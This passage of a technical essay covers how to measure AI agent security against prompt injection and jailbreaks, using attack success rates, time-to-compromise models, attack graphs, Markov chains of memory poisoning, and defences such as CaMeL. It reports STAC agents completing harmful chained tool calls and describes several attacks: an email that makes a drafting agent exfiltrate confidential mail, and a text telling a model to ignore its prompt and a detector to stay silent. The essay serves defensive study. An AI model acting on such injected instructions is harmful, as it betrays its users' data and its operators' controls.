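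A lower hazard does not necessarily mean better security. The conversation records suggest that Qwen3-Next often used its tools badly in Telugu and Hindi, so it complied with the request but did not produce what the phase required.

An attacker can also switch languages. Against GPT-5.1, attacks in English succeeded on 44% of prompts, while attacks in at least one of the seven languages succeeded on 77%. An attacker who uses all seven languages has up to seventy strategies instead of ten, so extra tries in English alone would probably have produced some of the increase.

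### From a malicious user to a planted instruction

In STING, the attacker is the user and the agent does what its user asks, so these are cases of misuse rather than compromise by a third party. The statistics would work equally well for indirect injection, but the test would need several changes.

A version of this measurement for agents would have to start with an honest user's task and put the attacker's text in something the agent reads while doing it. The attack would succeed if the agent took an action the user did not authorise. The attacker would mostly have no further turns, because someone who plants text in a web page cannot respond to a refusal during the session. Each strategy would therefore be a single planted text, and time would naturally be measured by the number of exposures. Each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal would need its own baseline hazard, since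 some goals fit much more naturally into some tasks than into others.

It is harder to decide how much feedback a test should give the attacker. STING's attacking model receives every reply, while a real attacker may only find out whether the stolen file arrived. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates indirect injection and shows the attacker the agent's visible actions after each try. That is realistic if the attacker practises on their own copy of the agent, but much less so if they are attacking a stranger's.

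Censoring would also change. A test of this kind might end because the user noticed something odd or the developer blocked the sender. That would break the Kaplan–Meier assumption that stopping is unrelated to the risk of compromise, because the attacks closest to working may also be the ones people notice. The usual solution is to treat detection as a competing event, and to report the share of agents compromised by each time and the share where somebody caught the attack first.

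### Why averages over successes mislead

The average number of attempts among successful attacks nearly always underestimates the effort needed to compromise an agent, because it leaves out the cases in which the attacker was still trying when the test ended.

Suppose testers attack 100 copies of the invented agent described earlier, which has a 2% hazard at every attempt, and stop after 20 attempts on each. About 33 copies fail, at about attempt 10 on average. If the testers average only these failures, they will report a mean of about 10 attempts, when the true mean is 50.

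If the agent were a hundred times more secure, attacks would succeed against very few copies, but those successes would still come at about attempt 10 on average, because a rare success is about equally likely at any of the 20 attempts. When the hazard is low and constant, the average number of attempts among successful attacks is roughly half the testers' limit, however secure the agent is.

Testers can correct the estimate by also counting the failed attempts on unbroken copies. In the first test, the 100 copies faced a total of about 1,660 attempts. Dividing 33 compromises by 1,660 attempts gives a hazard of 2% per attempt and a mean of 50 attempts to compromise, assuming the hazard is constant. If it may not be, testers can use the Kaplan–Meier curve, or report the average number of attempts within the limit, counting each unbroken copy as 20. The less secure agent then averages 16.6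 attempts out of 20 and the more secure one 19.96, which at least puts them in the right order.

The problem appears in Nellessen and Kachman's results, which average attempts to first success over solved tasks only, with a limit of 100 attempts. Against the agent used to train their attacker, a plainly instructed attacker had an ASR of 0.5% and needed 41.5 attempts on average. An attacker with adversarial instructions had a higher ASR, 1.7%, but needed 52.3 attempts. The better attacker looks slower, probably because it also solved some harder tasks, which the other attacker's average leaves out. The trained attacker never succeeded against Claude 3 Haiku, so it has no average there, although that is the most secure result possible.

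The paper's main comparison is a fall from 52.3 attempts to 1.3 after the attacker was trained. The trained attacker was certainly much better, with an ASR of 67.0%. But a single success at a random point in 100 attempts would come at attempt 50.5 on average, so the 52.3 figure may depend more on the 100-attempt limit than on the agent.

*IterInject* reports an average of 2.69 refinements per attack target for its full method, and treats a lower number as better. Its program stops refining a text when the attack succeeds, when it reaches a limit, or when it stops making progress. A low average can therefore mean that attacks succeeded quickly or that the program stopped early without succeeding. A version without the full history of earlier attempts averaged only 2.45 refinements, but it completed 34% of data thefts, compared with 60% for the full method.

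### The shape of the hazard

Suppose attackers compromise each of three agents in 30% of cases within 20 attempts. The first agent fails at the first attempt or not at all, the second has the same hazard at every attempt, and the third can fail only at the twentieth. A test that stops after five attempts would give compromise rates of 30%, 8.5% and 0%. How much effort testers need depends on which kind of agent they have, which they cannot know in advance.

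Two studies of consistency over many turns suggest that there is more than one kind of language model, though neither study measures compromise. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. Over 84,540 runs with eight models, 6.2% took the small reward at the first step and 17.6% had taken it by the end. These figures imply an average hazard of about 0.7% per step after the first, roughly a ninth of the initial hazard.

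Among the individual models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a spike at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small each had two peaks, one of them late, so a short test would have missed much of their risk.

The pooled figures should be interpreted with care because the runs differed. Telling an agent to behave like a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of taking the reward at each step by 8.65. Impatient agents drop out early, leaving the patient ones, so the pooled hazard can fall even if no agent becomes more patient.

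*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied how long a model sticks to a correct answer while a user pushes back with up to eight messages such as "Are you sure?". The authors analysed 36,951 turns from nine models and describe the risk of giving way as accelerating. They also tested the Cox model's central assumption, that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. This assumption failed for abrupt changes between consecutive user messages, whose effect varied over the conversation. STING's language comparison rests on the same assumption. If a language helps an attacker mainly on the first strategy, its hazard ratio is an average that may not describe any particular strategy well.

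The evidence for acceleration is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues rely partly on models that let risk speed up or slow down, whose prediction error was about half that of the Cox models. But one of these models had an error of 0.000 at the eighth turn, which is hard to believe because 52 of the 140 conversations used to test a warning system never failed. Mishandling censored conversations could produce such a result.

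### More turns can mean a different attack

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* gives reasons to doubt that testing single messages shows how a model will handle attacks in longer conversations. It compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose from 2.74% in single-turn attacks to 24.68% in multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, but Nova Lite's fell by 34.74 percentage points. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that standard tests miss, and independent researchers should repeat the work.

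That fall alone shows that the ranking changes. Nova Lite's single-turn rate must have been at least 34.74%, well above Gemini 3 Pro's, and its multi-turn rate at most 65.26%, below Gemini 3 Pro's.

The fall also shows that the single-turn rate cannot serve as the first step of a survival curve for the longer conversations. If the multi-turn attacks had begun with the same single message and then continued, the extra turns could only have added successes. The multi-turn attacks must have opened differently, and on Nova Lite those openings worked less well.

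An estimate of an attacker's effort applies only to the configuration tested, because settings also affect the result. In an otherwise identical test, turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn attack success rate by 44.83 points.

### Hours and dollars

Attempts are easy to count, but they can take very different amounts of work. A script can make a thousand in an hour, while an expert may spend a day on one. Some testers therefore record working time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says the team needs about five hours to jailbreak a model for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harms. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse.

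Working time includes the reading, thinking and discarded drafts that a count of attempts leaves out. The thirtyfold difference also shows that the time to compromise a model can depend on what the attacker wants. But these are rough figures from one skilled team, and a newcomer might take weeks or give up. A survival curve in hours would need data from many attackers, including those who gave up. The figures are for jailbreaks by a user, and hijacking an agent through a planted email could take more or less time.

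Labour and computing can be added together if both are measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, estimates the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (a method that works on many different requests) below an estimated $14,000. These two results are censored, meaning that the price is probably above $14,000 for attackers like these testers, but it could be $15,000 or $15 million.

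Measurements of an attacker's effort in hours or dollars mean little unless they include preparation. Nellessen and Kachman's trained attacker needed few attempts per task, but training it took 156 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. It then had an ASR of 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model it had never trained on. Someone defending that model would have seen only the few attempts made against it, not the training that preceded them.

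The attacker also pays for preparation only once. A text that hijacks one copy of a popular email assistant may well hijack others, and sending it to another user costs almost nothing. If an attack costs $14,000 to develop and goes to 10,000 people, the cost per target is $1.40. How quickly the assistant's developer finds and blocks the attack then matters more than the cost of the first success.

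## The view that compromise is a path through tools, memory and permissions

Suppose an attacker sends the same poisoned email to two companies that run the same assistant on the same model. The first company lets the assistant write to any address and keep notes between sessions. The second lets it write only to existing contacts and wipes its notes every night. The model may adopt the attacker's instruction equally often at both, but the first company is much more likely to have its contracts stolen. A success rate or an attack cost measured on the model alone would be the same for both.

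People who hold this view therefore measure the whole system. They map the routes by which a stranger's text could lead to a harmful action, and estimate how likely an attacker is to complete one and how long it would take. They also focus on the system because developers cannot make a model refuse every injected instruction, but can decide which tools it may call, what it may write to memory and who has to approve a payment. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, in which case the rest of the system has to provide all the protection.

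### Time to compromise in computer networks

The approach comes from network security, where intruders usually have to break into several machines to reach their target. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) estimates how many days an attacker would need to gain a given level of privilege on each component of an industrial control system. It uses these estimates to measure how much a set of security upgrades had helped.

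Their model has three processes. In Process 1, the component has a known vulnerability and the attacker already has an exploit (a working method of attack) for it, so the break-in takes one working day on average. In Process 2, the component has a known vulnerability but the attacker has no exploit ready. The attacker picks vulnerabilities one at a time and tries to find or write an exploit, which takes an average of 5.8 days per try. In Process 3, the attacker waits for somebody to discover a new vulnerability, or looks for one.

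The probability that the attacker is in Process 1 is

P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

where *v* is the number of known vulnerabilities on the component, *m* is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and *k* is the number of known vulnerabilities in the world, which was 9,447 in the database they used. If the component has any known vulnerability, the probability of Process 2 is 1 − P₁. The expected time for Process 3, in days, is

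t₃ = (1/s − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

where *s* is the share of vulnerabilities that an attacker of this skill can exploit. New vulnerabilities appear about every 30.42 days, and the attacker starts on average halfway through one of these gaps. The last term is the time it takes to get an exploit. The table gives the paper's values for *m* and *s*, and the waiting time that follows from them.

| Attacker | Exploits ready (*m*) | Share exploitable (*s*) | Expected time in Process 3 |
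|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 193 days |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 92 days |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 46 days |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 21 days |

The expected time to compromise is approximately a weighted sum:

T ≈ w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + w₃t₃

Each weight is the probability that its process is the one that applies. Process 3 runs all the time, but the model counts it only when the other two do not apply or have failed.

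In an invented example, the model gives an expert a 38% chance of having a ready exploit for a component with ten known vulnerabilities, and an average time to compromise of 4.0 days. If the owner fixes nine of the ten, the average rises only to 5.6 days, because the expert can still write an exploit for the last one. Fixing that one as well raises the average to 21 days.

Similarly, the upgrades in the case study removed 86% of the system's vulnerabilities, but the attacker's best route ran through a component that had lost only 42% of its own. The time needed to compromise that component rose by 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill. Counting vulnerabilities alone would have greatly overestimated the improvement. This is good evidence for looking at paths, although the times are rough. The researchers chose the one-day average for Process 1 "somewhat arbitrarily", and the shares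 in the table come from one expert's judgement of 20 vulnerabilities. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (2018) identifies mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the model and replaces the four skill levels with a continuous scale.

The times for single components still have to be combined into a time for the whole system. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) uses a "compromise graph", in which the nodes are stages of an attack and each edge gives the expected time to get from one stage to the next. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (Leversage and Byres, 2008) divides a network into zones and uses Markov chains to identify the attacker's likely strategies, with a model borrowed from research on how predators hunt. It produces an interval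 for the mean time to compromise, which managers can use to compare the benefits of security measures with their cost.

### AND and OR in an attack graph

An attack graph shows what an attacker can reach next from each foothold in a system. If the analyst gives every step a probability, two rules combine these into the probability that the attacker reaches the goal.

Where an attacker needs every step on a path, the probabilities multiply:

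P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Where either of two independent routes is enough, the attacker fails only if both fail:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The second rule gives wrong answers when the routes share a step. Suppose the email assistant has a 10% chance of reading a poisoned email. Once it has, the attacker can get a contract either immediately or through the assistant's memory, and each route works 90% of the time (all these numbers are invented). Each complete path then has a probability of 9%, and the rule for independent routes gives 17.2%. But the true probability cannot exceed 10%, because without exposure neither route is open. The right calculation adds the two paths and subtracts the probability that both work:

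0.09 + 0.09 − (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.099

This is the inclusion–exclusion principle. Bayesian attack graphs handle the same problem by giving each node a probability that depends on the nodes leading into it.

*Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (Neagu, Sterian and Irofti, 2026) applies these rules to a single computer. An attacker first gains an ordinary user's privileges through any of several chains of vulnerabilities, then needs one more chain to gain full control. The probability of full control is the probability of gaining user privileges times the probability that at least one of the later chains works.

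They estimate the probability of exploiting each vulnerability by dividing its Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10, by ten. They concede that this is not ideal, since severity and probability are not linearly related, but consider it good enough for their simulations. A CVSS score partly reflects how much damage a flaw could do, so a very destructive flaw can score highly even if it is hard to exploit. The advantage of using CVSS is that the scores are already available. Security organisations give each published flaw an identifier in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and an analyst can look up the scores for a whole network in minutes.

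There is no such source for injected prompts. A flaw in a web server is a particular mistake in particular versions of the program, and everyone who runs those versions has it. An injected instruction can take any number of forms, and each may work in one context and fail in another, so no single number could describe a model's vulnerability to prompt injection the way a catalogue entry describes a server flaw. If the developer changes the model, somebody also has to measure everything again.

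### How ATAG builds a graph for an agent application

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapted attack graphs to applications in which several agents work together. It extended MulVAL, an open-source tool that uses logical rules to derive attack graphs for networks.

The analyst starts by listing the agents, the model each one runs on and that model's known weaknesses. The list also includes which agents pass messages to each other, which can reach the internet or a mail server, and which lack a filter. A program then applies rules to these facts. Under one rule, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes the user's input, runs on a model with a relevant known weakness and has no input filter. Under another, the next agent is vulnerable if it receives messages from the first, has a suitable weakness of its own and can reach the mail server. The program continues until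 it can draw no new conclusions, and the chain of conclusions is the attack graph.

One of the two case studies is an application that answers email. An orchestrator receives the user's request and assigns the work to other agents. A fetcher retrieves the messages, two more agents sort them by type and urgency, and a drafter writes and sends the replies. The attacker first sends an email that makes the application reveal its instructions in a reply. A second email, disguised as an urgent work request, makes the drafter search the mailbox for confidential messages and send details of them to the attacker. The drafter needs no special access for this because its job already includes searching the mailbox and sending replies.

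ATAG's graph contains every step of this attack, but Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for the attack scenarios they then tested. The case studies therefore show that such rules can describe a known attack, but not that the tool would find one nobody had thought of. The rules also start the chain at the orchestrator, although the attacker's text enters through the mailbox. If the analyst recorded an input filter on the orchestrator, the path would disappear from the graph, even if the filter only checked the user's requests and the poisoned email still got in.

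This reflects a general limitation of purely logical graphs, which can only show a filter as present or missing. A real filter stops only some attacks, and an operator needs to know what share it stops.

ATAG does include a way to score paths. Gandhi and colleagues started a database of model weaknesses that records, where available, the attack success rate from the original study. ATAG scores a path by multiplying the scores of the preconditions for each step and, where there are several ways to reach an intermediate goal, taking the highest score. This is a reasonable way to decide which path to fix first. But the score would be too low as a probability, because an attacker with several routes is more likely to succeed than one with only the best route. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%, but the score would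 be 30%.

The inputs are a bigger problem. At the time of the paper, the database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, taken from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. In one record, an attack that plants a malicious file among the documents an assistant searches succeeds 64% of the time on a small Llama 3 model and has a severity of 4.0. Dividing the severity by ten would have given 40%. The 64% is at least a measurement, but it comes from one attack on one model in one experiment and might be far off for the same model in an email application. The case studies include no path scores, and the graphs contain no times.

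### A chain with memory

An attack graph can say that a stored instruction may lead to a harmful action. To say when, it needs a clock. An absorbing Markov chain provides one: it is a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities until it enters a state it cannot leave. For the example assistant, let the clock count sessions and let there be three states. In the clean state, the memory contains nothing from the attacker. In the planted state, it contains the attacker's instruction. The harmful action is the absorbing state. These are the invented probabilities of moving from one state to another in a session:

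| Current state | Clean | Planted | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.993 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Planted | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A clean assistant has a 0.2% chance per session of doing what the attacker wants immediately and a 0.5% chance of storing the instruction for later. Once the instruction is in memory, it has a 50% chance per session of taking effect and a 10% chance of being overwritten or deleted.

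Let *C* be the mean number of sessions until the harmful action, starting from the clean state, and *P* the mean starting from the planted state. Each mean is one session plus the expected time remaining after it:

C = 1 + 0.993C + 0.005P

P = 1 + 0.1C + 0.4P

The second equation gives P = (1 + 0.1C)/0.6. Substituting this into the first gives C ≈ 164 sessions and P ≈ 29. If the developer stops the assistant from writing to memory, only the direct route is left, and the mean is 1/0.002 = 500 sessions.

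Starting with all the probability in the clean state and applying the table 100 times puts about 46% of it in the harmful action, which is the chance of compromise within 100 sessions. Without memory, the chance is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%.

About 68% of compromises come from an instruction stored in memory. An instruction in the planted state eventually either takes effect or is removed, and the chance that it takes effect is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or five sixths. Each clean session therefore adds 0.005 × 5/6 ≈ 0.0042 to the risk through memory and 0.002 directly.

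A test that starts every run with an empty memory would miss all of those. It would measure only the first session's hazard, which is 0.2%. The hazard rises to 0.45% in the second session, because some assistants now carry an instruction in memory, then to 0.55% in the third, and levels off at about 0.62%. A tester who assumed that it stayed at 0.2% would overestimate the mean time to compromise, putting it at 500 sessions.

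The chain can also compare possible defences. Halving the chance that an instruction is planted, to 0.25%, raises the mean time to compromise from 164 to 246 sessions. Tripling the chance that a stored instruction is removed, to 30% per session, raises it only to 196, because half the instructions take effect in the first session after planting, before they can be removed. Removal would help much more if instructions usually lay dormant for months.

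These results depend on invented numbers and on the assumption that the probabilities stay fixed. An attacker who learns from failures could make that assumption false. McQueen and colleagues warned in their 2005 paper that the assumptions behind Markov chains do not necessarily suit an intelligent adversary.

Measured inputs would also be uncertain. If testers watched 1,000 clean sessions and saw five plantings, they would estimate the probability of planting at 0.5% per clean session, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16% to 1.16%. Over that range, the mean time to compromise falls from about 300 sessions to 87, even if the testers know all the other probabilities exactly.

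### Detection, containment and distance

An operator may discover the attack before it does any harm. To include this, the chain needs a second absorbing state for detection, so that a run ends with detection or the harmful action, whichever comes first.

Suppose that in each session with a planted instruction, the operator has a 20% chance of noticing the instruction and shutting the assistant down. This reduces the chance that the instruction stays planted from 40% to 20%. After 100 sessions, about 38% of assistants have been compromised, 9% have been shut down before being compromised, and 53% are still running. Without detection, 46% would have been compromised.

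The mean time until a run ends, in either compromise or shutdown, is now 158 sessions. This is shorter than the original 164, even though the assistant is safer, because shutdowns now end some runs. If the operator instead cleans the memory and puts the assistant back to work, detection becomes another way to remove the instruction, and the mean time to compromise rises to 196 sessions.

Dehghantanha defines *time-to-contain* as the time from the start of an incident until an operator or an automatic cut-off stops it. The paper recommends measuring it in drills, such as setting off a harmless endless loop and timing the response, and reporting the median together with the slowest cases. An agent stuck in a loop is easier to notice than a false note among hundreds of genuine ones, so these drills will probably give times that are too short. Incidents that nobody ever detects are censored because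 they have no containment time, and leaving them out would make the operator look faster.

For a delayed attack, the result also depends on which event counts as the start of the incident. If the incident starts when the agent stores the instruction, containment can still prevent the harm. In the invented chain, half of all planted instructions take effect within one session and 70% within two, so an operator who always needed two sessions to respond would be too late in most cases. In the *MemSecBench* example, a poisoned document misroutes a payment 44 days later, so an operator could take a month to respond and still prevent the loss.

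*Privilege-escalation distance*, another of Dehghantanha's measures, is the smallest number of steps in the graph from any untrusted input to any privileged action. It can be calculated without probabilities, and a larger distance means an attacker has more barriers to get through. In the example assistant, a stranger's email enters the context and the context leads to an outgoing message, so the distance is two. If a person had to approve every message to a new address, the distance would be three.

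The distance takes little compute to calculate and is useful for finding places where a stranger's text is one step from a payment. But it counts barriers and does not account for their strength. It ranks four steps as safer than one, even when an attacker would complete the four in 66% of attempts (90% success at each step) and the one in only 1%.

The distance also depends only on the shortest route. The route through the assistant's memory has four steps: into the context, into memory, back into a later context and out in a message. Removing the assistant's permission to write to memory triples the mean time to compromise in the invented chain, but would leave the distance at two. An analyst who has probabilities can fix the first problem by giving each step a length of −log(p), where *p* is its probability of success. The shortest route is then the most probable one, but the measure still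 ignores every other route.

### When a simple chain is not enough

In a Markov chain, the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the system has been there. An instruction stored 50 sessions ago is therefore as likely to take effect in the next session as one stored yesterday. This assumption may be reasonable if the trigger is a common word in the user's requests, but it is wrong if the trigger is the end of the month.

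Two instructions with the same average wait before taking effect can pose different risks. Suppose an instruction takes ten sessions on average to take effect, and each session has a 10% chance of removing it. If it also has a 10% chance of taking effect in each session, it does so before being removed half the time. If it always waits exactly ten sessions, it lasts long enough to take effect only about 35% of the time.

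A semi-Markov model handles this by letting the waiting time in each state follow its own distribution, which can have any shape. The next state still depends only on the current one. McQueen and colleagues' three processes suit such a model well because their durations have different distributions. Process 1 never takes more than five days, for example, while Process 2 has no upper limit. An agent's operator would need a semi-Markov model if they measure time in days, because an assistant may have twenty sessions on a Monday and none at the weekend.

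Simulation becomes necessary when the parts of a system affect one another and a model of them would need too many states. Ten agents that can each be clean, planted or compromised have 3^10 = 59,049 joint states, and a table of transitions between them would have about 3.5 billion entries. A simulation follows only one possible history at a time. It can also draw each uncertain input from a range, so that the result reflects the uncertainty in the inputs. *A Model-Based Time-to-Compromise Estimator to Assess the Security Posture of Vulnerable Networks* does this for computer networks, with attackers of different skill and both known and undiscovered vulnerabilities. However, a simulation needs a distribution for each input, and for injected prompts these are mostly missing.

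### Does the system around the model matter?

If this view is right, changing the system while keeping the same model should change how often attacks succeed. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues tested this by running eight well-known agent designs on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with research tasks built from 91 factual questions. They introduced 14 classes of attack gradually over several turns, through channels such as user messages, retrieved documents, memory and messages between agents.

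The study counts a "security break" if the agent calls a tool without authorisation or with unsafe arguments, acts on the authority of the wrong person, stores or adopts corrupted instructions, or gives a wrong answer because of the attack. This definition is much broader than one limited to unauthorised actions that serve the attacker. It includes a poisoned memory that never has a further effect, and attacks that only run up the victim's bill.

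The mean break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph, which has a structured flow of control, to 51% for AutoGPT. Agents with more tools, more retries and weaker separation between planning, memory and tools tended to have higher break rates. The researchers gave all the agents the same prompts, tools and budgets where they could, but kept differences that were part of an agent's design. The study therefore compared whole designs, and doesn't show which feature caused the 22-point gap.

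When features were removed one at a time, switching off permanent writes to memory reduced breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35% in two of the agents. Switching off retries greatly reduced attacks on the victim's budget. Loosening the settings raised breaks through code execution from 22% to 49% and breaks through delegation to other agents from 18% to 46%. The success rates of poisoned documents and manipulated plans rose by less than ten points, so tighter limits on tools and budgets would probably not help much against those attacks.

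The paper's exact figures need caution because some of its results are inconsistent. It marks all eight agents as exposed to direct prompt injection, which by its own rule means a break rate of at least 30% for each, but it also reports an average rate below 20% for the same class of attack under the same settings. Repeating part of the experiment on another model gave different rates but the same relative differences between designs, which makes the general finding more believable than any single percentage. That finding also agrees with *INFUSE*, where most attacks that had worked in a simple harness failed against the same models in commercial coding agents.

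A system can also be unsafe even when every individual permission looks reasonable. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, studied sequences of individually harmless tool calls that cause harm in combination. In their example, an agent compresses an important document to save space, deletes the original because a copy exists, and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only remaining copy.

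Over 483 such cases and eight models, the agent completed the harmful final step in 91.2% of cases on average. The attacker in these tests was the user, who spoke to the agent directly and knew in detail what tools and data it had. The agent also received an invented history in which it had already carried out the earlier steps. The result therefore does not predict how often a planted email would succeed. The rate was 35.5% on real tools with an attacker who had to discover what was there. It was 12.5% without the prepared sequences, but there were only 32 tasks, so the difference is about seven tasks.

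The sequence also explains only part of the success. In 390 of the cases, a single request for the final step worked 72.8% of the time, against 95.1% for the full attack. Asking the agent to weigh the consequences of the whole conversation before each action cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6% on the first attempt, but by the third attempt the rate was back to 86.7%.

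The deleted document shows why an attack graph needs to include system states as well as tool calls. A graph with one node for each tool call would show three permitted actions and no attack. The analyst also has to include the state in which the archive holds the last copy, because the routine clean-up is harmful only in that state.

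## The view that a probability cannot assure security

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) that attackers look for gaps for a living, so they will find even a 1% gap in a defence. He would therefore consider a defence that cuts the success rate of attacks from 10% to 1% inadequate, even though it looks like a large improvement whether one counts attempts, dollars or completed paths.

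The argument works best against averages. Suppose testers try 1,000 injected texts on an agent, and 999 of them never work but one always does (invented numbers). The ASR is the average over all the texts:

(999 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.1%

An attacker only cares about the best text, which works every time. Once somebody finds it, they can send it to everyone who uses the agent. The ASR would also be 0.1% if every text worked once in a thousand tries, but that agent would be much harder to attack. Testers can report their best attack separately, but it is only the best of the attacks they thought of.

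Willison also objects that a developer can't know how good a partial defence is. A parameterised query is certain to stop SQL injection, but nobody can tell what an AI filter for malicious prompts will miss.

*The Economist* proposed in 2025 that AI engineers should work like Victorian bridge builders, who built in redundancy because they could not trust the quality of their iron. In *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”* (2025), Willison agrees that software built on language models needs such tolerances, but disagrees that they can provide security. An attacker, unlike traffic on a bridge, looks for the weakest point. Redundant defences can also fail together, as in Willison's favourite early example, a single text by Marco Bueno that tells the model to ignore its prompt and the injection detector to report that nothing happened.

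The view has official support. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and wants developers to rely on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary program code that limits what the system can do. But he also calls prompt injection a residual risk that organisations have to manage, and Willison conceded in 2022 that defences that work 95% of the time may be good enough for some applications. Their position is therefore narrower than the slogan about failing grades, because they think a low probability is inadequate only where one successful attack would do serious harm.

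Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed methods published between 1981 and 2008 for expressing security in numbers, many of them borrowed from economics and reliability theory. He found the validity of most of them "strikingly unclear" because researchers had not checked them against data from systems in use. Better data could resolve this objection but not Willison's, since he would reject a 1% failure rate even if the figure were perfectly accurate.

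### Making actions impossible

The alternative is to make some actions impossible whatever the model outputs. David C passes on a rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger cannot send messages from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to either.

Willison's version concerns data theft. An attacker needs an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and outside communication is usually the easiest. His newsletter post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) also quotes a stricter principle from a paper on design patterns: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action.

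Applied crudely, these rules would forbid much of what people want from an assistant, such as reading an email and then answering it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH, describes CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), an attempt to allow such tasks safely.

### How CaMeL works

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL with an example request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a meeting reminder.

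1. A "privileged" model reads the request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. This model never sees the email.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second, "quarantined" model, which reads the email but has no tools. This model has to return a value of a fixed type, in this case an email address.
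3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from an untrusted value is untrusted too, so Bob's address is untrusted because it came from an email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that inspects the tool, its arguments and their tags. The policy for sending email might allow known addresses and ask the user about all others.

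The program already exists when the email arrives, so an injected instruction cannot add a tool call to it. The email could still give a false address for Bob, so that the reminder goes to the attacker. Willison's 2023 proposal, which used the same two models but no tags, had this weakness.

Under CaMeL, the attack on the invented email assistant would fail on the Monday. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, so the plan searches the inbox, has the quarantined model summarise the results and displays the summary. The line about copying contracts could distort the summary, but the plan has no step that writes to memory or sends a message.

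### What the guarantee costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL, with and without its policy checks, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Utility here means the share of user tasks that the agent completed correctly when it was not under attack.

| Policy checks | Model | Utility | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
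| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The checks roughly halved utility. With only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 37.5% figure runs from about 11% to 64%. By contrast, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss of utility on AgentDojo "comparatively modest". The loss probably depends on the tasks, since several of the banking tasks require the agent to act on a file's contents, which a strict policy has to block.

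The table is weak evidence that the checks improve security. If the checks made no difference, all five successful attacks would have occurred in the unchecked runs by chance about 4% of the time. The repeated runs of each case are also not independent. Most of the protection came from fixing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

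Even so, the separation failed in a way its designers might not have expected. Two of the five successful attacks involved a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file. The case for policy checks depends more on blocking attacks like this than on the difference between the measured rates.

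### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL's protection depends on trusting the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the output of some tools. It also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly, which Garby and colleagues found it does not always do. For example, a program can set a variable to "rich" and change it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the interpreter does not mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals something about the balance. An attacker who controls only an email cannot write that program. But when a plan fails, CaMeL gives the planner error messages that may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, but nobody has proved that the censoring is enough.

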